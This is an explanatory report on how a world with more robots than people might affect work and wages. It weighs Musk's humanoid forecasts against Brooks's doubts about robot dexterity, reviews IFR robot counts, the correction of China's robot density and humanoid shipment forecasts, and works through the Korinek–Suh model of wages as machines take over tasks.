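# Work and income in a world with more robots than people

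## What a robot majority would mean for work and income

A robot majority means that working robots outnumber living people. The best-known person to predict one is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. At Davos on 22 January 2026 he told Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that "there'll be more robots than people", but he gave no date. He meant humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape and can do many kinds of work in places that suit the human body. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he argues that output is the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, so a world that builds enough of them will reach a point where people can think of nothing more to ask for. His examples were minding children, feeding pets and looking after elderly parents, for whom there are too few young carers. When Fink asked what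 would become of human purpose, Musk replied that there cannot be both abundance for everyone and work that people have to do.

Elon Musk has suggested for years that humanoid robots might outnumber people. Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people*, quoted him saying so at a Tesla investor event, where he added, "It's not even clear what an economy is at that point." On 1 September 2026 he told a Group of 20 meeting that there would be over a billion humanoids within ten years, each five times as productive as a person, according to the Chinese financial news item *马斯克：十年后，10亿机器人产出将超过全人类* (华尔街见闻, 2026). Later that month Jin (2026), in *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет* on a Russian technology site, reported that he also predicted a hundred billion robots in twenty years, or about twelve for each person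 alive today.

### The case against humanoids

Humanoid companies promise a machine that can step into existing manual jobs and do them as well as people, for less money. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent decades at MIT and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the belief that this will happen any time within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

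Brooks argues that a humanoid makes economic sense only if it can take over a job without anyone rearranging the workplace, which requires hands with something close to human dexterity. Tesla and its rival Figure hope to achieve this by training robots on video of people using their hands. But video doesn't record touch or force, which people rely on constantly, as when finding a key at the bottom of a bag. Brooks grants that learning from huge amounts of data has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But he says engineers in each of those fields had first worked out how to capture and prepare the right signal, and he sees nobody doing the same for touch.

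Two of the objections readers raised under the essay are good ones. One commenter noted that sceptics once said no machine could master language from text alone, without experience of the things words refer to, and language models did it anyway. Another, who researches robot manipulation, reported that his group's soft-fingered hands handle objects robustly with no sensing at all.

Brooks has kept to his view. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecast that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to stand next to unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism. A walking robot twice as tall needs about eight times the energy to keep its balance, and that energy is released when it falls. Musk's favourite example is the care of old people, but Brooks wrote in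 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in the summer of 2026 that he had yet to see a solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot doing even one of the basic jobs, such as helping a person out of bed or onto the toilet.

Progress elsewhere has been very fast. At the humanoid games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record. The best time a year earlier had been over 20 seconds. Understanding AI (2026) reports the result along with a warning from Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, that people, himself included, are poor judges of which robot feats are impressive. Running is also a small part of most jobs. According to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, Musk concedes that the hand is the hard part but still expects "a very useful robot" at scale around the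 end of 2027.

Both men have a financial interest in the question. Much of Tesla's promised growth depends on its humanoid, Optimus, and Brooks's current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses. They also disagree less than it may seem. Brooks expects plenty of machines called humanoids within fifteen years, but with wheels for feet and, often, simple grippers for hands. His argument concerns what the robots in a robot majority would be able to do, and it doesn't rule out such a majority.

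### Numbers, tasks and owners

The phrase "more robots than people" combines three separate questions: how many robots there are, how many of the economy's tasks they can do, and who owns them.

We can learn little about work and income from the number of robots alone. By Brooks's count, iRobot, which makes the Roomba, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and each only cleans floors. Ten billion of them would outnumber people, but nearly everyone would still go to work. Even for humanoids, the total depends on the definition. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) puts only 6,000 of the 36,000 sold in the first half of 2026 in the full-size, intelligent class that Musk is talking about.

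A better unit is the worker-equivalent, the amount of machine capacity that does the work of one person. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a robot that matched human speed and never stopped would do the work of a little over four people. Musk's factor of five therefore implies a machine slightly faster than a person and almost never out of service. A robot that ran nonstop at a quarter of human speed would still do the work of about one person. If Musk's forecast for the mid-2030s is right, a billion robots would do the work of five billion people, compared with the roughly three and a half billion who have jobs today. Robots would then produce more than humans do while people still outnumbered them by more than eight to one, so the point at which robots become a majority has no special economic meaning.

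Robots' abilities matter more than their number. Musk has described his robot as potentially "a generalized substitute for human labor over time", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*. If that comes true, almost any large and growing robot population would affect wages drastically. If robots stay good at some tasks and hopeless at others, even a much larger robot population could leave people with plenty of paid work. The robot count also excludes software that takes over office tasks.

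Incomes would also depend on who owns the robots. Fink twice asked Musk whether the gains would be broad or narrow, and both times Musk answered about supply. He said robots will be so numerous that everybody has one, AI companies will seek as many customers as they can, and the cost of AI is falling almost every month. That may all be right, but it doesn't explain where the customers would get their money. Someone whose wage has disappeared needs another income to buy even cheap things. Musk calls the outcome he expects "universal high income". Fink had suggested a different answer at the start of the session, probably unintentionally, when he asked the audience to imagine pension funds that had bought Tesla shares at the flotation. A pensioner who holds such shares earns from the robots whether or not anybody needs her labour.

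Musk's figures are also hard to reconcile with equal shares. Jin reports that Musk foresees each person directing thousands of robots. A hundred billion robots would let at most a hundred million people, a little over one in a hundred, direct a thousand each, leaving none for anyone else. Musk may have had a later date in mind.

### The economics of one warehouse

Economists use a few concepts to describe what machines do to work, and a hypothetical warehouse can illustrate them. It ships 10,000 parcels a day and employs 100 workers at $200 a day each, so labor costs $2 a parcel. The building, shelving and land add another $1, bringing the total to $3.

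A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A warehouse job includes unloading lorries, walking to the shelves, picking out items, packing them and dealing with breakages. Suppose walking takes up half of every shift, and the company brings in wheeled robots that carry the shelves to the workers, at a cost of 40 cents a parcel. The company now needs 50 people instead of 100 to handle the same 10,000 parcels. The loss of the other 50 jobs is an example of the displacement effect, the fall in demand for workers when machines take over their tasks.

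The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. A parcel now costs $2.40, and if the warehouse passes the saving on, its customers save $6,000 a day. They can spend that on other things, and if all of it ended up as wages, it would pay for 30 jobs at the old rate. Or they can order more parcels, in which case the warehouse itself rehires. To restore all 50 jobs that way, a 20 per cent price cut would have to double the warehouse's trade, which is unlikely. So some of the lost work comes back, usually in a different place and for different people.

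The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. In the warehouse, the labour share has fallen from two thirds ($2 of every $3) to about 42 per cent ($1 of every $2.40). Of the $10,000 a day that paid the 50 workers, $6,000 now goes to customers as lower prices and $4,000 to whoever supplies the robots. Output has not fallen. A country can grow richer while its workers' share shrinks, and whether the workers end up worse off depends on whether their share shrinks faster than the country's income grows.

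Automation also creates new work, such as freeing jammed robots, redrawing floor plans and doing tasks the machines can't. Some of it is minor, like the gig work Brooks describes, which pays around $20 for shutting a door that a passenger left open on one of Waymo's driverless taxis. Some of it is on a larger scale, like the 30,000 jobs Musk promised Austin for building robots. New machines have usually needed people to make and tend them, so this promise need not contradict his prediction that robots will outproduce all humans, although *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026) argues that it does. Still, 30,000 jobs, though many for one city, are very few compared with a billion robots, and a robot that can do any manual task can also build robots.

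How far the process goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose robots become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If firms respond by using 5 per cent more robots per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Firms then spend about 5 per cent less on robots for each dollar of wages, and the labour share rises. If they use 20 per cent more robots per worker, the elasticity is 2, spending on robots rises by about 8 per cent relative to wages, and the labour share falls. The dividing line is 1. Below it, neither input can easily replace the other. If robots carry parcels but a person must still pick each item, cheaper robots make the picker's wages a larger share of the cost.

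Musk's formula that output equals productivity per robot times the number of robots holds only if robots can do everything that production requires. If one necessary task stays with people, that task limits output, and each additional robot adds less than the one before.

Wages follow a related logic and tend towards the value of what one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Suppose one more picker would bring the warehouse $260 a day after all other costs. At a wage of $200 the manager hires, managers elsewhere do the same, and their competition for pickers pushes the wage up. Meanwhile, each new picker adds a little less than the one before, because the number of aisles and packing tables does not grow with the staff. The manager stops hiring when the last picker adds only as much as she costs. But a single big employer in a small town can pay less than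 the marginal product, and a union may get more.

Robots can raise or lower that value. A robot that does the walking lets each picker handle twice as many parcels, so a picker is worth more to the warehouse, at least while there are enough orders to keep her busy. A robot that does the picker's whole job for $60 a day limits her wage, since no manager will pay a person $200 for the same work, and that limit falls as robots get cheaper.

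### Older versions of the worry

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory manager promises that artificial workers will make goods almost free and release people from labour. People stop having children, and the robots, which governments have armed as soldiers, kill nearly everyone. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when we find ways of saving labour faster than we find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and expected that within a century people would be several times richer and might work fifteen hours a week. He thought the difficulty would be knowing what to do with the free time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, addressed income more directly in his book *Robot* (1999). He pictured fully automated companies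 paying taxes that fund everyone's pension, with governments gradually lowering the retirement age until almost the whole population has retired. Moravec had also observed in 1988 that adult intelligence tests are easy for computers, while walking and grasping as well as a one-year-old is hard. Brooks and Musk still disagree about roughly this point.

### Indirect evidence

No country has had a robot majority, so all evidence about its effects is indirect. Counts and sales forecasts cover the number of machines but include almost nothing about the tasks they do. Economic models can describe an economy in which machines do everything, but their results depend heavily on assumptions such as the elasticity of substitution. Studies of regions and firms that installed industrial robots measure actual jobs and pay, but these robots, the reprogrammable jointed arms used in car plants, can do only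 a handful of things. Employment records since AI entered office work cover only a few years and concern software rather than physical machines. Guaranteed-income experiments gave a small number of people modest sums for a limited time, while everyone around them kept working. A few populations have lived partly on unearned income for decades, but in a world that still needed human labour to produce it.

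## How many robots there are, and what forecasters expect

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association. That is one for every 1,660 people. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reported in September 2026 that this stock had grown 9 per cent in a year and more than doubled in seven. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots during 2025. Of these, 354,000, or 59 per cent, were in China, and almost 38,500 were in the United States, which ranked second.

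The IFR estimates the number of robots in use from sales figures, which it gathers from nearly all manufacturers, directly or through national associations. By convention, it assumes that a robot works for about twelve years. In 2025 factories installed 600,000 robots and the estimated stock grew by about 420,000, so about 180,000 were counted as retired, though some of those are probably still in use.

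IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Most robots that meet this definition are arms. It excludes machines built for a single job and wheeled carriers such as most of the million or so robots in Amazon's warehouses.

IFR expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. A market analyst at Interact Analysis similarly expects shipments to grow 6.7 per cent a year to 2030 (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). These are forecasts of steady growth in a mature industry. If installations stopped growing at 806,000 a year and each robot lasted twelve years, the stock would level off at just under 10 million.

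### The correction of China's robot density

Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is the usual measure for comparing robot use across countries. Until April 2026, the published figure for China, the world's largest user of industrial robots, was about three times the correct one.

*World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), put China's density at 567 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2024, third in the world and ahead of Germany and Japan. Many people concluded that China had overtaken rich countries even after allowing for its size. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, argues that this kind of figure is based on too few workers. IFR reported 1.76 million robots in China in 2023 and a density of 470, which implies about 37 million factory workers. China's economic census for that year found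 105 million, plus 18 million self-employed. The 37 million figure closely matches "urban non-private units", a category in the Chinese statistical yearbook that omits private companies and rural ones. With 105 million workers, the density would be 167, well below the American figure of 295.

In April 2026 IFR adopted newer Chinese employment data and published a robot density of 166 for China in 2024, which ranked it 22nd. The world average for the same year fell from 177 to 132, although the number of robots had not changed.

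The figures of 166 and 167 are close partly by luck. China had about 2.03 million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 per 10,000 workers implies about 122 million workers. IFR therefore now seems to include the self-employed. The blogger excluded them and used the previous year's smaller robot stock. Both methods are defensible and lead to the same conclusion about China's rank.

According to figures published in November 2026, South Korea led in 2025 with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469. The world average was 152. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* (2026) also gives 452 for Japan, 323 for the United States and 193 for China, which now ranks 19th. South Korea's figure was 1,220 a year earlier, but its factories installed 30,000 robots in between, so the drop is probably due to a revised estimate rather than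 mass scrapping of machines.

Even in South Korea, factory workers outnumber robots by more than nine to one. The worldwide ratio is about 66 to one, although factories have used robots for sixty years.

### Service robots and humanoids

Robots outside manufacturing are counted separately. ISO defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment, in personal or professional use. Companies and institutions bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 per cent more than the year before, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of IFR's announcement. Nearly half, 117,500, move goods. Hospitality robots are the second-largest group, mostly mobile guides, information points and screens on wheels for remote visitors, and floor cleaners are the third.

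This is a count of one year's sales, so it can't be added to the stock of 5 million industrial robots. It also leaves out medical and consumer robots, which IFR counts separately. Sales of consumer robots grew by 37 per cent. Household robots make up most of any total that includes them. iRobot's 55 million cleaners alone are eleven times the industrial stock, though many must be broken or unused by now.

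Humanoids are a tiny share of all robots, and the firms that track them disagree about how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts of shipments for the first half of 2026. The research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint counted 19,100 and more than 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times the number a year earlier, according to ifeng's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Counterpoint's count for the first three quarters passed 38,000, with over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

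Part of the disagreement must come from definitions. IFR counts only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 centimetres, and found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025. IDC's total includes small, cheap models that parents can order online to teach or entertain a child. IDC valued the market for the half-year at a little over $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot. Its growth rates imply an average of about $37,000 a year earlier, so the average price fell by roughly a fifth, perhaps partly because more of the robots were small.

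Who buys humanoids matters more for work and wages. IDC found that 69 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, shows and displays, and mostly government-backed centres where people operate robots to record training data. That share was down from 83.8 per cent in 2025, but it left fewer than 8,000 humanoids for factories, shops, warehouses, tourism and homes combined. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places. Bank of America, using an earlier Counterpoint projection, had expected warehouses, car plants and other factories to take 72 per cent of installations by 2027. That could still happen, but the market hasn't moved that way so far.

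IFR also reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a remote human operator. A robot with a full-time operator still needs a worker, though it may let that person work from elsewhere, which could greatly affect wages if they live in a poorer country. According to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), IFR believes that institutions and companies bought most of the 2025 humanoids to develop and improve AI models. Today's humanoids therefore probably replace almost no human labour.

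### Forecasts for humanoids

Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*) looks too high. By Counterpoint's count, reaching it would take about 52,000 shipments in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. Morgan Stanley's first forecast, 28,000 for China alone, was too low, and the bank raised it to 50,000 in the middle of the year (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Whether the new figure turns out right may depend on whose count one uses.

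IDC expects more than 750,000 shipments in 2030, a forecast it raised by about half in September 2026. Bank of America expects 1.2 million. The gap is modest for forecasts on this subject, and both figures are of the same order of magnitude as the number of industrial robots factories will be installing by then.

The forecasts for the middle of the century are much larger and rest on much less evidence. Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, with 62 per cent of them in homes. It argues that workforces are ageing, wages in care and logistics are rising, and employers will buy imperfect robots because they can't find people. The bank also expects the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid, which cost about $35,000 in 2025, to cost less than $17,000 by 2030.

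Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that about a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050. It expected nine in ten of them to be in industry and commerce, almost the reverse of Bank of America's forecast. In December 2024, Citi forecast 4 billion "AI robots" by 2050, but that category includes household cleaning robots and self-driving vehicles, and only about 650 million of the total are humanoids. The table compares these forecasts with Musk's predictions and the United Nations' population projections.

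| Forecaster | What the number covers | Robots | Year | Projected population | Robots per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Humanoids shipped that year | 750,000 | 2030 | 8.6 billion | 0.01 |
| Musk | Humanoids | 1 billion | 2036 | 8.9 billion | 11 |
| Musk | Humanoids | 100 billion | 2046 | 9.5 billion | about 1,050 |
| Citi | Humanoids | 650 million | 2050 | 9.7 billion | 7 |
| Citi | All "AI robots" | 4 billion | 2050 | 9.7 billion | 41 |
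| Morgan Stanley | Humanoids | 1 billion | 2050 | 9.7 billion | 10 |
| Bank of America | Humanoids | 3 billion | 2060 | 10 billion | 30 |

Only Musk predicts that robots will outnumber people. Bank of America forecasts 3 billion robots, fewer than one for every three people, and its date is fourteen years later than the one by which Musk expects 100 billion.

If makers ship 60,000 humanoids in 2026, about what Counterpoint's figures suggest, his nearer prediction of a billion in use ten years later would require shipments to multiply by two and a half every year. In the last of those years, factories would have to make roughly 600 million. Shipments are now growing faster than that, by a factor of four or five a year. But products that start from almost nothing often grow this fast for a few years, and heavy manufactured goods rarely keep it up for ten.

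Tesla's own plans are far smaller. At the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026, Musk said that a line at its plant in Fremont, California, was starting up, would reach volume production in the last quarter of 2027, and would eventually make a million robots a year. *马斯克：超级智能和人形机器人技术，或将带来“全民高收入* (胡, 2026) also reports that Musk acknowledged that demonstrations are easy, while a robot that works reliably with no engineer watching is an extremely hard problem. One line of that size would need a thousand years to build a billion robots, so his prediction depends on hundreds more lines, at Tesla or elsewhere.

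Nearly everyone who publishes robot numbers gains from large ones. Musk told the same meeting that robots would eventually bring in about 80 per cent of Tesla's revenue, and the pay package shareholders approved for him in 2025 includes delivering a million robots among its targets. Banks earn fees when robot companies raise money, and their clients trade the shares. Market research firms sell reports on growing markets. IFR belongs to the robot makers, although its counts of past sales are much harder to inflate than a forecast for 2060, and its outlook is the most cautious of these. Brooks has a stake in lower numbers. These interests don't make a forecast wrong, but they make agreement among several forecasts weaker evidence than it looks, especially as the forecasters draw on one another's data.

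### What it would take to build 8.3 billion robots

If the stock of industrial robots kept growing at 9 per cent a year, it would go from 5 million to 8.3 billion, the number of people alive now, in about 86 years. Allowing for population growth adds only two or three years. At 20 per cent a year it would take 41 years, and at 50 per cent, 18. A forecast of when robots might outnumber people therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the stock grows and how long that growth can last, rather than on how many robots there are now.

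Robots also wear out. If each lasts ten years, a stock of 8.3 billion needs 830 million replacements a year to stay level. The world makes between 90 and 100 million cars, vans, lorries and buses a year, and over a billion smartphones. Factories would have to make robots about nine times as fast as motor vehicles, though not quite as fast as phones. The 3 billion robots that Bank of America forecasts would need 300 million replacements a year. Ten years may be too high an estimate for a machine with dozens of motors that works day and night.

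Building 830 million humanoids a year looks less daunting by weight. At around 60 kilograms each, they would come to about 50 million tonnes, perhaps a third of the weight of the vehicles the world builds each year. Certain components could be an obstacle, though steel, aluminium and plastic would not. The compact motors in a humanoid's joints use rare-earth magnets, and industry estimates run from two to four kilograms of magnets per robot. Even at two kilograms, the robots would need about 1.7 million tonnes of magnets a year, several times what the world now produces, and China dominates that production.

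Each robot needs a processor powerful enough to run its AI model on board, and Musk told shareholders that the semiconductor industry as it stands can't supply enough of them for humanoids at large scale. Tesla plans to build its own chip factory, called Terafab. Musk has a reason to stress the shortage, since he is asking investors to back the factory, but the point seems sound. Manufacturers can make a billion phone processors a year, but those are smaller and cheaper than the chips Tesla has in mind, and robots would compete with data centres for production.

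The robots' electricity use would depend on how hard they work. At an average of 300 watts, which is between what a humanoid uses standing still and walking briskly, 8.3 billion robots running day and night would use about 70 per cent as much electricity as the world generates today. If they worked eight hours a day, they would use a little under a quarter. A billion robots running nonstop would need around 8 per cent, which power companies could probably add within about a decade if customers were willing to pay.

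Cost is a harder constraint. Bank of America expects the parts alone for each robot to cost $17,000 in 2030. At that price, 830 million robots a year would cost $14 trillion, which is about 12 per cent of the world's annual output and nearly half of what the world now invests each year in buildings, machines and equipment. Buyers would spend that much only if the robots earned it back. A robot could do that easily if it did a full-time worker's job, but hardly at all if it needed someone to supervise it. Cheap robots that can build other robots would ease most of these limits at once, but they would first need capable hands. IFR lists dexterous manipulation among the unsolved problems, along with safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case in industry.

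### When experts think machines could do all human work

No survey seems to have asked experts when robots will outnumber people. Several have asked when machines could do all the work people are paid for, which affects wages more directly.

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, it asked some of the 2,778 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

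The dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, though they ought to be about the same, since machines that can do every task can do every occupation. People may picture a whole job, including its awkward parts, when they hear "occupation", and something more neatly defined when they hear "task". Or they may have no settled view, so the wording shapes their answers. The dates also change from year to year. One year earlier, the answers to the same questions were 2060 and 2164. Both questions are about what would be feasible, and actual use could come much later.

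Respondents to the 2016 round expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and to do mathematical research by around 2060. Robots missed the laundry date, but AI has already made great progress in mathematics, decades before the forecast date.

Economists tend to expect less upheaval than AI researchers do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters about the future of the American economy. Even when asked to assume very rapid AI progress by 2030, the economists typically forecast that about 55 per cent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62 per cent now, and they attributed only around half of that fall to AI.

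Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI from the previous eighteen months and found that most had been too cautious. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

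That is a good reason to doubt the later dates in the surveys, at least for work done on a computer. It applies less to robots, because Todd was scoring software, which a company can copy to a million customers overnight. Forecasts for robots have been both too low and too high. IFR expected 575,000 industrial robots for 2025, and factories installed over 600,000. Morgan Stanley's first forecast for Chinese humanoids in 2026 was too low, and Bank of America's for the world looks too high. Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year, and the company fell far short.

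## Models of an economy where machines can do every task

Economists build models to work out what a person's labour would be worth beside large numbers of robots. The most useful one here is in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, then both at the University of Virginia. They model what happens to output and wages as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task that people can do.

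### A line that moves through the tasks

Korinek and Suh break all work down into very small tasks and order them by how difficult they are for a machine, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computing each task takes. By that measure, as in Moravec's observation, arithmetic is easy and walking over rough ground is hard. At any moment, both machines and people can do the tasks below a certain level of difficulty, and only people can do those above it. As technology improves, that level rises.

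Korinek and Suh accept the common reply to worries about automation, that new jobs have always appeared, but they think new jobs consist of old tasks in new combinations. Their example is prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what one wants, typing it in, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before the job existed. If machines can do every small task, they can also do jobs that nobody has thought of yet.

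Much therefore depends on whether there is a hardest task that people can do. There presumably is one, because the human brain has finite computing capacity, and once automation passes it, machines can do every task. Korinek and Suh also model the case where tasks get harder without limit, so that some always stay with people. That could happen because a few tasks are extraordinarily hard, or because society refuses to hand over some jobs, such as a judge's.

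Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up only poorly for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ (sigma), is therefore below 1. The other symbols are:

- Y is output.
- K is the stock of machines, in worker-equivalents. In the model it stands for all capital, but one unit does the work of one worker in any task below the line.
- L is the number of workers.
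- Φ (phi) is the share of tasks below the line, from 0 to 1.
- A is the level of technology, meaning how much one unit of work produces.
- w is the wage, and R is what one worker-equivalent of machinery earns for its owner.

As long as workers are scarce, output and the wage are:

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) × [(1 − Φ) × Y/L]^(1/σ)

These get much simpler when σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use in their simulations:

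Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

w = [(1 − Φ) × Y/L]² / A

R has the same form as w, with Φ in place of 1 − Φ and K in place of L.

Firms spread the machines over the tasks below the line and the workers over the tasks above it. Workers are scarce when each machine task gets more work than each human task. The human tasks then limit production, so one more worker adds more output than one more machine, and the wage is higher than R. Economies have been in this position for the last two centuries.

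As the line moves up, machines spread over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Every task gets the same amount of work when Φ reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some of them move to tasks that machines do equally well. These workers earn no more than a machine does, and because workers can move between tasks, neither do the others. So w = R = A, output is A(K + L), and the labour share is L/(K + L).

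Musk's formula for output is correct in this second region if it counts people as well as robots. It therefore becomes correct slightly before machines can do every task.

### Ten machines for each worker

Suppose the economy has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of 1,000. One robot for every living person would supply about that many machines per worker if Musk's factor of five is right, since fewer than half of all people have jobs. Let σ be 0.5 and A be 1. The table shows what happens as machines become able to do more of the tasks while their number stays the same.

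| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Earnings per machine | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In an economy with 100 equally important tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 workers, the effect of automation on wages depends on how many tasks machines can do. When they can do 50, each of those tasks gets 20 machines, and each human task gets two workers. The productivity effect is strongest here, because machines are so plentiful that their owners earn almost nothing from them and nearly all the gain goes to workers. When machines can do 90 tasks, each of those gets about 11 machines, and each of the ten human tasks gets ten workers. Workers are then almost as plentiful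 per task as machines, and the displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect.

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. As that share rises to 91 per cent, output grows by half and the wage falls by almost four fifths. At that point, workers earn what they would have earned with no machines, although the economy produces eleven times as much. Whether they are poor then depends on how much of the income from machines reaches them.

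The fall in wages can be more abrupt. Korinek and Suh model the same ten-to-one economy with an elasticity of 0.2, which makes it even harder for one task to make up for another. The wage rises until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then drops by about 85 per cent by the time they can do 91 per cent. For most of that process, workers would see no sign in their pay of the coming fall. The fall ends at the same point in both cases because K/(K + L) doesn't depend on the elasticity.

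The wage depends more on the share of tasks left to people than on the number of machines. If machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage is 1.2 with ten machines for each worker and about 30 with a hundred, so in that case workers benefit from more robots. If machines can do every task, the wage is 1 whether there is one machine for every hundred workers or a hundred machines for each. This is why Brooks's argument about dexterity matters more for pay than any forecast of robot sales.

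### The race between automation and investment

The number of machines is fixed in the table, but people build more machines as the return on them rises. While workers are scarce, adding machines raises the wage and automating more tasks can lower it, so the change in pay depends on which happens faster.

For the case in which some tasks always stay with people, Korinek and Suh work out exactly how fast is too fast. In the long run the stock of machines grows each year at

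(A − ρ − δ) / η

where ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how much people dislike having their consumption vary over time. They set A at 0.5, ρ at 4 per cent, δ at 10 per cent and η at 2, which gives 18 per cent a year. They then compare this with the speed at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks.

Up to half that speed, 9 per cent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. If 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks went to machines each year, wages would grow by 10 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow but more slowly the faster automation goes. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up and the wage falls to A and stays there. (For the middle range, the published result has the labour share tending to one. That looks like a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output, so the share must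 tend to zero.)

These speed limits look generous because people in the model save a lot. With the same parameter values, people put 56 per cent of output into new machines, about twice the share the world invests today. They do so because a machine that can do nearly any task earns back half its price every year. If investors hesitated, or if factories ran short of magnets and chips, wages would start to fall at a lower speed of automation.

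Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures. In all of them, machines can do 61 per cent of tasks at the start, and the labour share is 66 per cent, roughly that of a rich country.

In the first scenario, business as usual, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, for ever. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, as it has in rich countries for a century, and wages grow almost as fast.

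In the next two scenarios, the number of tasks is finite, and machines can do all of them after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Korinek and Suh took these dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2023 expected AGI within five to 20 years. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. With the starting values, the wage falls to a little over a third of its initial level and stays there while output grows by 18 per cent a year, doubling roughly every four years. The labour share keeps halving at about the same pace, because the number of machines keeps growing while the number of workers stays the same.

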